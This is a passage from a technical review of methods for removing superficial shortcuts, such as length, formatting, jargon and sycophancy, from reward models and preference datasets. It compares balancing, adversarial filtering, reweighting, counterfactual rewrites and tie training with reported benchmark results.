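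Real preferences also vary like this, though less neatly. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* finds that long answers with lists, bold text, tables and links win more often on some prompts than on others. Users differ too. Bulleted lists have an average effect of only 0.03 in log-odds, but the standard deviation across users is 0.15. A baseline that used only the number of bullet points would score close to 50% on these votes and would not detect that some users like lists and others dislike them. Tastes in links, emojis and tables vary even more.

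Single-feature tests of HH-RLHF can miss a feature that has opposite effects in different parts of the dataset. Oprea and Bâra found that length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence on which response people chose. That makes a strong, uniform preference for any of them unlikely. But politeness could make a response more likely to be chosen in the helpfulness comparisons and less likely in the harmlessness ones, and the two effects would cancel out, as they can for length.

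## How far does removing or reweighting pairs fix the shortcuts?

Removing or reweighting pairs can reduce one measured cue's predictive power to near chance, but it often lowers accuracy, and a reward model sometimes still rewards the cue. The clearest result so far comes from a benchmark of true and false answers, not from preference data.

### Balancing response lengths

The simplest repair for a length shortcut is to discard pairs until the longer and the shorter response win equally often. Singhal and colleagues did it this way:

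1. Sort the pairs into narrow bins by the difference in length between the two responses.
2. In each bin, count how often the longer response won and how often the shorter one did.
3. Discard pairs at random from the larger group until the two groups are equal.

If the longer response won 300 pairs in a bin and the shorter one won 200, balancing the bin removes 100 of its 500 pairs. Over a whole dataset, the share of pairs removed is at least the gap between the win rates of longer and shorter responses. This minimum is about 11% on WebGPT, where the longer response wins 55.7% of the time, and about 26% on RLCD.

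The researchers also tried confidence-based truncation, which ignores length. The pairs on which their reward models were most confident mostly followed the length rule, so they suspected that a small set of easy pairs was teaching the bias. They averaged each pair's score gap over training, kept the low-confidence pairs, about half the data, and trained a new reward model on them. The table shows each model's accuracy, with the correlation between length and score in brackets.

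| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |

Balancing removed the preference for length on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but accuracy fell by eight or nine points. Some of that fall is harmless, because the test pairs presumably kept their original skew, and a model that ignores length loses the accuracy it gained from that skew even if its judgment is no worse. Still, the balanced WebGPT model was barely better than guessing, so without length it had apparently learned little. The Stack Exchange model is more encouraging, because it reached 61.9% accuracy without relying on length.

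On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. Singhal and colleagues favour the explanation that a few easy pairs can still influence training more than many hard ones, even when each side has the same number of pairs. The reward model may also have learned to reward something that accompanies length in newly generated answers, such as detail, even though length no longer predicted the label in its training data.

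Truncation left most of the correlation in place on WebGPT and RLCD, and it reduced accuracy on Stack Exchange more than balancing did. It also halved the training set. Without a model trained on a random half for comparison, the results don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from having less data.

The best result came from using the balanced Stack Exchange reward model in reinforcement learning. The chat model's answers then averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 after training with the ordinary reward model. Simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers to those trained with the ordinary reward model 57% of the time, which is fairly convincing because the annotators may favour long answers. Balancing failed on RLCD, where answers shrank only from 94 to 82 tokens and won 44% of comparisons. Truncation gave win rates of 44% on WebGPT and Stack Exchange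 and 50% on RLCD.

### Letting weak classifiers choose what to drop

Balancing requires someone to name the shortcut first. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, instead removes whatever simple classifiers find easy. *WinoGrande* (2019), which describes a test of commonsense reasoning, introduced it as a cheaper form of an earlier method that retrained a large model in every round. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI:

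1. Fine-tune a language model on a tenth of the data, then set that tenth aside.
2. Use the model to compute an embedding of every remaining example.
3. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
4. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Remove a batch of the highest-scoring examples, provided they exceed a threshold, and return to step 3. Stop when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

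An example that 20 classifiers predict, 19 of them correctly, scores 0.95 and would be among the first to go.

To test AFLite on a known cue, the researchers built artificial datasets in which 75% of the examples contained a feature that gave away the label. After AFLite removed many of those examples, a linear classifier could no longer solve the task, but a more flexible one still could.

On SNLI, the filter kept 182,000 of 550,000 examples, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% on the original data to 62% on the filtered data. The drop is less striking because the filter used RoBERTa's own embeddings to decide which examples were too easy. Tests from outside SNLI are more informative. The first three rows below come from HANS, where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. The others come from a set of stress tests. Each figure is an average over five training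 runs.

| Test | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in another order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, a run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Removing two-thirds of the examples at random lowered accuracy on all five tests. The filtered subset is the same size but recovered the lost accuracy and did much better on HANS, where shortcuts are most harmful. Its HANS scores were unstable, with a standard deviation of 15 points in the third row. Filtering made little difference on the other tests, and on one with distracting text it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 72.0%.

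A developer could apply AFLite to preference pairs by computing embeddings of the responses without the prompt, so that the filter removes pairs whose label is predictable from the responses alone. But it would also remove pairs in which one response is garbled or insulting. The labels of those pairs are predictable for a legitimate reason, and AFLite can't distinguish them from pairs whose label is predictable because one response contains a list.

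### Deleting every formatted pair

Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which either response had bold text or a list, which removed 57% of their 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs. (Argilla's filter for the Orca pairs, which targeted ties and low scores, removed nearly as large a share.) They then measured how often a reward model trained on the remaining pairs preferred the formatted one of two otherwise identical responses. They also measured its accuracy on RewardBench, excluding test pairs in which only one response had the format.

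| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| All pairs, separate format score | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting pairs eliminated both preferences, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in every category. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller dataset, which is probably right, but they did not check this by training on a random 43% of the pairs.

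The method in the last row avoids the drop in accuracy. Its reward model produces two scores and is trained so that their sum predicts the label. An extra term in the loss pushes anything correlated with bold text or lists into one score, and the developer uses only the other. The model can therefore learn from formatted pairs without keeping the preference for formatting.

The effect of deletion was also easy to reverse. Zhang and colleagues took a filtered dataset and added a few pairs in which the chosen response was formatted and the rejected one was the same text unformatted. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51.0% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%, and the preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. If the 0.14% is a share of the 71,600 pairs, it amounts to only about 100 pairs.

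So few pairs can have such a large effect because, once every formatted pair is gone, no remaining pair shows a formatted response losing, and the model can lower its loss on the new pairs only by rewarding the format. Pairs that slip through an ordinary filter would have less effect, since their responses usually differ in content too. But a developer who deletes formatted pairs from one dataset and then mixes in another dataset could easily bring the bias back.

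Zhang and colleagues used the reward model trained on filtered data to rank responses for DPO training of a Llama chat model that already tended to use bold text and lists. The chat model still used both more often after training.

### Pruning true and false answers

Namjoo and colleagues tested a fix more thoroughly than anyone has tested one for preference data. They used the version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer per question. They fitted a logistic regression to six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its vocabulary is. The model had an AUC of 0.715, where guessing gives 0.5. Without the two negation features, the AUC was 0.592.

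Their program, Audit-Prune, works like this:

1. Fit the classifier and note which way each feature leans. In TruthfulQA, for instance, true answers have more negations on average.
2. Score every pair by how strongly it reinforces those leanings.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, then refit the classifier and recalculate everything.
4. Repeat until the AUC on held-out pairs falls to a chosen limit, here 0.53.
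5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above the limit.

Only features that differ between a pair's two answers in the usual direction count toward its score. Each of these adds the size of the difference times the size of the classifier's weight for that feature. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for word count, and true answers usually have more of both. If a pair's true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than the other answer but fewer words, the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Word count adds nothing because in this pair it already works against the shortcut.

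The program kept 476 of the 790 pairs and brought the AUC down to 0.528, barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.048). This required refitting after each removal. When the researchers instead ranked the pairs once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. Presumably, removing pairs that lean one way eventually makes another feature the best remaining cue, and a fixed order can't adjust to that.

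They also ran AFLite on the same pairs, using embeddings of the answers. At 476 pairs, the AUC was 0.603 with AFLite and stayed at 0.715 for random subsets. But the comparison favours Audit-Prune, because the AUC is based on the same six features that Audit-Prune was designed to neutralize. Retraining Chandak and colleagues' answers-only classifier on the 476 pairs would be a harder test.

A smaller benchmark is useful only if it still measures the same ability. Across 14 open language models, the ranking on the 476 remaining pairs had a correlation of 0.915 with the ranking on all 790. Random subsets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full ranking, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set, so pruning changed the ranking slightly more than removing pairs at random usually would. Some change is desirable if certain models had been benefiting from the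 cues. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the rankings of stronger models could change more or less.

The most useful experiment tested whether the cleaned data teach better habits. The researchers took nine language models, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representation of the answers to tell true from false. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs that reversed the cues, so that the false answer was long, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true one was a bare statement. Another 131 pairs had naturally written answers. These are the averages over the nine classifiers:

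| Training pairs | Cues reversed | Natural answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| Random 476 | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| Cleaned 476 | 58.5% | 60.6% |

Cleaning clearly helped when the cues were misleading, and it did little harm on natural answers. The gain over the full dataset was statistically significant for five of the nine classifiers, but two of those five still scored below 50%. One of the two, based on Llama 3.2 3B, rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, so it evidently still relied on the misleading cues, though less than before.

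Pruning also changes the mix of questions in a dataset. The program removed 44% of TruthfulQA's deliberately misleading questions, where "no" is often the right reply, compared with 35% of the others. If refusals predicted the label in preference data, similar pruning could remove many pairs in which the refusal was the better response. A developer could run the same program with features such as length and list count, but would first have to decide which features raters ought to ignore.

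### Reweighting instead of removing

Reweighting keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts in the loss. If the longer response wins 60% of pairs and the shorter wins 40%, giving the first group a weight of two-thirds makes the two groups count equally. This affects the average loss in the same way as discarding a third of the first group at random, but the model still trains on all the text.

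Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculated a separate weight for each pair without specifying a feature. They specified the bias through RM-Bench, which has three versions of every response: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. On Easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style. On Hard ones, the wrong response does, and on Normal ones the styles match. A reward model that likes elaborate answers therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The method has five steps:

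1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of the model, and record each version's loss on every training pair and on the three RM-Bench groups. If a pair's loss tends to fall when the Hard loss falls, giving that pair more weight should improve the model on Hard.
3. Choose a target, in this case a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard.
4. Calculate the smallest change in the weights that should produce it.
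5. Retrain on the reweighted pairs.

They applied this to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and 74,508 pairs from the Skywork reward data. They had dropped another 2,504 pairs because truncation had cut the text before the prompt ended, which made the two responses identical. About 5% of the calculated weights were negative. For those pairs, they swapped the labels and used the weight's absolute value, much as Movva and colleagues swapped labels to stop a reward model from giving refusals low scores.

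| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Target for the three groups | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Separate targets for five kinds of prompt | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the simpler target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The reward model became much less dependent on style but no better at recognizing the correct response, since accuracy on Normal fell slightly. On chat, accuracy on Easy and Hard ended almost equal at about 66%, while on code neither changed.

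The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the outcome, so the gain on Hard comes partly from fitting the test. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, and accuracy on it fell with both targets, even though they consulted it when choosing their settings.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on the Easy version of these dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had treated these pairs as examples of length bias, cutting their average weight to 0.27 and swapping the labels in 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 without weakening the gain on Hard. An advantage of changing the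 data is that someone can look up which pairs caused a problem.

A cruder version that weighted pairs only by their difference in word count overcorrected. Accuracy on Hard rose to 72.0%, but accuracy on Easy fell to 46.3%, and the model lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. The researchers matched this version's strength to that of their own method and did not tune it, so a gentler length correction might have done better.

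Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The same weights also raised Hard scores for other sizes of Gemma, by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for the 27-billion one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model. Reweighting a small dataset is far from a substitute for curating a very large one. A Llama reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers curated 26 million pairs, scores 86.5% on Hard and 97.0% on Easy.

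### Why not balance everything?

If one balanced feature leaves others, a developer could try to balance them all. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this would destroy the dataset. They start with four film-review phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

If each word in a sentiment dataset appears once with each label, no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Preventing that would require adding texts that contain "very good" and are labeled negative. Balancing every longer combination too would leave the model nothing to learn, because no text would predict its label.

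Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that there is an intermediate level of balancing that removes the bad cues and keeps the useful ones, or that an algorithm could find it. They also wouldn't want to reach it, because people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who gets a present is pleased. Balancing a dataset so that recipients are disappointed half the time would remove that useful piece of common sense.

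They also describe an arms race in which larger models find subtler cues. They use this to explain why scores on HellaSwag, an adversarially filtered test, rose from 47% when it came out to 93% within a year or two. The scores would also have risen if the models had simply become better at the task, so the rise is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper concedes in a footnote that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization, as AFLite did on HANS.

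If a preference dataset were balanced on every feature of the responses, each response in a pair would win as often as it lost, and only the prompt would determine which one was preferred. Mao and colleagues built a dataset close to this by copying pairs and reversing the labels, but ordinary training on it made their reward model less accurate.

### When one fix strengthens another shortcut

Removing a shortcut doesn't remove the incentive to find one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama chat model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward model's score. The penalty changes the reward, not the training pairs, but the aim is the same as in length balancing. With the strongest penalty, they found these changes compared with no penalty:

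| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. With the penalty, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

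The researchers explain the rise in confidence by noting that hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them. Reward models also tend to score the resulting confidence favourably. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the answer, which would lower accuracy without any new shortcut. Either way, a rise in confidence as accuracy falls is a bad result.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, because the outcome depends on which chat model will be trained. For example, if one model's short answers are careful and another's are blunt, the same repaired reward model, with the same test scores, could improve the first model and make the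 second overconfident.

One published method corrects reward models' scores for length after training. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses pooled together. Within individual prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models tested preferred shorter responses after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whichever direction that had been.

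Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce such biases, and none reported enough to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved. A partial-input baseline cannot show this either, because it too is a score on fixed data. If its accuracy falls to 50% after filtering, the visible cue no longer predicts the label in that dataset, but a chat model trained on the filtered data could still exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the repaired reward model to train at least two different chat models, or to pick the best of many responses from each, and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting responses.

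## Does adding counterexamples work better than removing pairs?

Adding counterexamples usually preserves accuracy better than removing pairs, but it tends to weaken a shortcut without eliminating it. The evidence is thin because only one of the studies below tried both on the same data.

The earlier example of the empty compliment shows how adding pairs can break a correlation. Suppose that exactly one response in each of 100 pairs contains a compliment, and that this response wins in 60 of them. The table shows the bonus a reward model would learn to give compliments after each repair if it ignored everything else in the responses.

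| Repair | Compliment wins | Compliment loses | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Remove 20 pairs in which it wins | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Add 20 pairs in which it loses | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Add 50 pairs in which it loses | 60 | 90 | −0.41 |
| Add 100 ties with random labels | 110 | 90 | 0.20 |

Removing 20 pairs and adding 20 counterexamples both bring the bonus for compliments to zero, but removal also discards anything else the model could learn from those pairs. Adding too many counterexamples makes the model penalize compliments. Ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, shrink the bonus but don't reverse it.

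### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Singhal and colleagues tried random pairing, which labels a prompt's rejected response as chosen over a response that won under a different prompt. In the egg example, "Boil it for twelve minutes" would beat a good, detailed answer about mending a bicycle tyre because it is about eggs, even though it is wrong for a soft yolk.

The table shows each reward model's accuracy, with the correlation between length and score in brackets.

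| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| With random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

Accuracy didn't fall on any dataset, and the correlation fell by between a third and a half, although the method doesn't refer to length. This is probably because the added pairs reverse the roles of the responses. If a developer adds one such pair for every original pair and uses each chosen response once as a loser, every response wins once and loses once. Length, formatting and stock phrases are then equally common among winners and losers, so a classifier that sees a response without its prompt can't learn to predict whether it won.

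A reward model sees the prompt, however, so it can learn to match topics and still prefer the longer of two on-topic responses. Suppose it gives on-topic responses a bonus of 5, which is enough to get almost every added pair right. If it also keeps a bonus of 0.41 for the longer response, its average loss on the added pairs rises by only about 0.003, even if the off-topic response is always longer. On original pairs in which the longer response wins 60% of the time, the same bonus lowers the loss by 0.020. This length preference matters because reinforcement learning mostly compares on-topic responses.

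The chat models trained with these reward models had mixed results. On WebGPT, answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and simulated annotators preferred them to answers from ordinary training 49% of the time. On Stack Exchange, the win rate was 58%, but length hardly changed. On RLCD, answers grew from 94 to 112 tokens and won only 44% of comparisons, although the reward model's correlation with length had fallen.

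### The robust reward model

*RRM*, a paper from Google DeepMind, extends the same idea. It starts from a causal graph in which responses can affect the label by two routes, one through how well each response serves the prompt and the other through features of the responses alone, such as length or bold text. Ordinary pairs aren't always enough to distinguish these routes. If the better response is always the longer one, either route could explain every label.

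To separate them, the researchers shuffled the dataset twice, which gave each prompt its own two responses and four from other prompts. Six responses make 15 possible pairs, labelled by three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, keep the original label (one pair).
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins (eight pairs).
- If neither belongs to the prompt, call it a tie (six pairs).

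This adds 14 pairs for every original one, many of them too easy to be useful. The researchers scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its probability was off by at least 20 percentage points. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs made 2.4 million, which implies that the model was off by that much on about a third of the new pairs it scored.

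The ordinary and robust reward models both started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The robust model averaged 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary one. It was more accurate on hard chat questions (65.6% versus 51.5%) and safety (83.9% versus 78.5%), but less accurate on reasoning (90.6% versus 94.6%).

The researchers then had each reward model label new responses and trained a chat model on the labels with DPO. In the table, MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations graded out of 10, and the win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The second row shows ODIN, an existing method that trains a separate score for length, much as Zhang and colleagues did for formatting.

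| Reward model | MT-Bench | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| Separate length score | 8.39 | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| Robust | 8.31 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| Robust, without the ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

The raw win rate rose by only two points, so most of the 19-point gain after adjustment comes from winning about as often with much shorter answers. This is still an improvement, and it suggests the robust model learned more than topic matching. The ties made almost no difference.

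In another test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen training responses. When the reward models picked the best of many answers, the robust one was less likely to choose an answer that began with the phrase.

The paper claims to prove that the added pairs remove the link between superficial features and the label. But the original pairs are still skewed, and the loophole in random pairing also applies here. The robust model also trained on more than three times as many pairs as the ordinary one, so some of its gain may come from the extra training.

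The second rule assumes that a rejected response is still acceptable. That is reasonable for a slightly dull answer but not for a dangerous one, and one of the source datasets is about safety. If a user had asked about bombs, the rule would label instructions for building one as better than a polite answer about an unrelated topic.

### Rewriting a response to add the shortcut

A more targeted method is to add a suspected shortcut to a rejected response. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had tested in reward models. They looked for pairs in the Skywork data in which neither response had the feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. Each new pair consists of the original chosen response and the rewritten rejected response.

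For example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure can become one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The rewrite differs from the original rejected response mainly in jargon, and it is still ranked below a response that was already better. To keep the training data from becoming too unusual, the researchers also added ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

After fine-tuning on these data, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. RewardBench scores stayed almost the same, so the fine-tuning did little or no harm to general accuracy.

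The average hides large differences between features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models' original preference for structure roughly matched people's, and their preference for sycophancy was slightly weaker. Every new pair trained them against these features, which moved them away from human preferences. To use this method well, a developer has to know both which feature to target and how much people like it.

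In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) start from the qualities that make an answer good, so they don't have to name the shortcuts. A language model lists these qualities for a given question, such as accuracy or clarity, and then rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one of them. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so they reuse the same two versions with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Their method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, but it still depends on the language model's judgment of quality.

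Rewrites can also introduce a new shortcut, the style of the model that wrote them. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs, GPT-4o's rewrite is always the rejected response, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalizing GPT-4o's phrasing. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It compares DPO training on pairs from two models with training on pairs from a larger pool of models, holding the prompts and the difference in quality fixed. The training scores differed substantially, which the paper attributes to signals specific to the two models.

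Double rewriting, which Bharadwaj and colleagues used for their test pairs, would help here because GPT-4o would then have written both responses. Another option is to make the rewrite the preferred response in half of the pairs.

### Why ties shrink a shortcut

Tie training adds counterexamples in the form of equally good response pairs that differ in a superficial feature, and chooses each pair's winner at random. DPO or reward model training then uses these pairs without changing the loss.

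Random labels on pairs of equally good responses train the model to give less weight to superficial differences. If the model's scores for the two responses differ by 1, its loss is 0.31 when the label favors the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.81. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 either way. A gap between the scores raises the loss more when the label goes against it than it lowers the loss when the label matches, so the average loss is lowest when the scores are equal. Since the responses are equally good, the gap can come only from the weight the model gives to their superficial differences.

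Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive how far the weight falls. The simplest case has one superficial feature. Let x be the chosen response's amount of the feature minus the rejected one's, and let w be the feature's weight, so that it contributes wx to the score gap. When gaps are small, the loss on a pair is approximately

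loss ≈ 0.693 − wx/2 + (wx)²/8

In the original pairs, let M be the average of x and V the average of x². In the ties, x averages zero because the labels are random, but x² has some positive average T. If the original pairs make up a share α of the training data, the average loss is

average loss ≈ 0.693 − αMw/2 + [αV + (1 − α)T]w²/8

The ties add nothing to the middle term, which rewards the model for using the feature, but they add to the last term, which penalizes large weights. The loss is lowest at

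w = 2αM / [αV + (1 − α)T]

For the compliment, x is 1 in 60 pairs and −1 in 40, so M is 0.2 and V is 1. Without ties, w is 0.4, close to the exact value of 0.41. With as many ties as original pairs, w is 0.2, as in the first table. Because the formula squares the differences, a tie in which the feature differs twice as much counts four times as much. If ties make up 30% of the data and T is five times V, w falls to about a third of its original value.

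The ties don't directly shrink the weight on quality, because the two responses in each tie don't differ in quality. This is an advantage over penalizing all large weights.

The same paper proves that more data of the same kind generally won't remove a shortcut. In its analysis, a feature can gain weight because it is more common in chosen responses or because it varies with quality, but these two effects can cancel. If labels depend only on quality, apart from the randomness in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model can measure quality directly, enough ordinary data will bring that feature's weight to zero. So a correlation with quality isn't enough by itself to create a lasting shortcut.

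### Testing ties on hotels

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size almost always pointed to the better hotel. The researchers then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed.

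| Training | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so the ten-point difference in the last column can't come from extra data. Oddly, the best model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. A model that ignored the details should do equally well on both. This one may have learned to penalize them slightly, or one test may have been harder than the other.

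In a separate experiment, a small neural network's accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Accuracy reached about 70% when a quarter of the data were ties.

*tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post by the researchers, argues that ties have two advantages over counterexamples that target one feature. Ties can weaken shortcuts nobody has thought of, if some of the tied responses differ in them. They also stop affecting a shortcut's weight once it reaches zero, whereas targeted counterexamples can push it past zero, as they did for structure.

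Developers may already have suitable pairs. The post suggests letting annotators mark two responses as about equally good, and says some companies seem to collect such judgments and then discard them. Another way to get such pairs is to have a model change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then check the result. Assigning the labels at random would also keep the rewriting model's style from predicting the winner.

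The weakness is that someone has to judge when two responses are equal. If annotators like compliments, they may call a pair a tie when the complimenting response is worse, and training will then preserve some of their bias. When a reader raised this problem, the post's author agreed that ties can't improve on the best judgment available. Ties can still help if careful judges pick them and hurried judges labelled the rest of the data.

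*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) finds some ties automatically by checking whether two responses state the same fact. That works for factual questions, but it is much harder to check whether two condolence messages are equally good.

### Selective Tie Learning

Some ties are a waste of training. If a model already gives both responses the same score, the tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore choose ties in four steps:

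1. Train a model on the original pairs.
2. Build a pool of candidate ties by changing a known superficial feature of chosen responses.
3. Measure the model's score gap on each candidate and keep those with the largest gaps, in either direction.
4. Train a new model from the same starting point on the original pairs and the selected ties.

A large score gap between equally good responses suggests that the model is using a shortcut. The researchers also tried a method that needs more computation and estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the feature. It did about as well on a new version of the hotel task and slightly worse on a second task, in which the safe response always won and usually contained more blue-diamond emojis.

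With 5,000 original pairs and no ties, the Llama model was right on only 30.5% of hotel pairs when the correlation was reversed. These are its results with ties, again with the correlation reversed:

| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

On hotels, adding a quarter of the ties gave nearly the full benefit. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on ordinary emoji pairs fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. Part of that loss is intended, because counting diamonds usually gives the right answer in those pairs.

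Retraining the hotel model from scratch reduced its average squared score gap on new ties from 27.4 to 0.5. When the researchers instead continued training the original model on all 2,000 ties, its accuracy improved, but the gap rose to 32.8. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed that the continued model still responded strongly to irrelevant details.

The method depends on knowing the shortcut, since the researchers use that knowledge to build the pool. They point out that their theory doesn't cover the ties in *RRM*, because two responses written for other prompts can differ in quality as well as style. Training on those ties could also weaken legitimate preferences, such as the preference for clear text over garbled text. Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has yet shown that selected ties reduce length bias or sycophancy in ordinary preference data.

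### How the methods compare

| Method | Effect on the shortcut | Accuracy | Data | Must someone name the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing by length | Correlation near zero on two of three datasets | 7 to 9 points lower | Discards at least 11% of WebGPT and 26% of RLCD | Yes |
| Random pairing | Correlation down by a third to a half | Same or up to 2.6 points higher | Reuses existing responses | No |
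| Robust reward model | Chat model's answers 29% shorter | 3.5 points higher on RewardBench | Adds 1.7 million pairs to 700,000 | No |
| Rewrites | Gap with human preference rates halved | Almost unchanged on RewardBench | One GPT-4o rewrite per new pair | Yes |
| Ties (hotel task) | Accuracy up from 64% to 87% with the cue reversed | Unchanged with the cue intact | Ties added to the original pairs | Not if annotators supply the ties |

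Only the first two rows come from the same experiment. On RLCD, random pairing gave higher accuracy and a weaker correlation with length than balancing did. On the other two datasets, balancing removed more of the correlation but reduced accuracy far more. The Stack Exchange chat models did about equally well with simulated annotators, but the balanced one used 148 tokens per answer instead of 256. That is a good reason to choose balancing if a developer's main concern is length, at least where the data contain other cues to quality.

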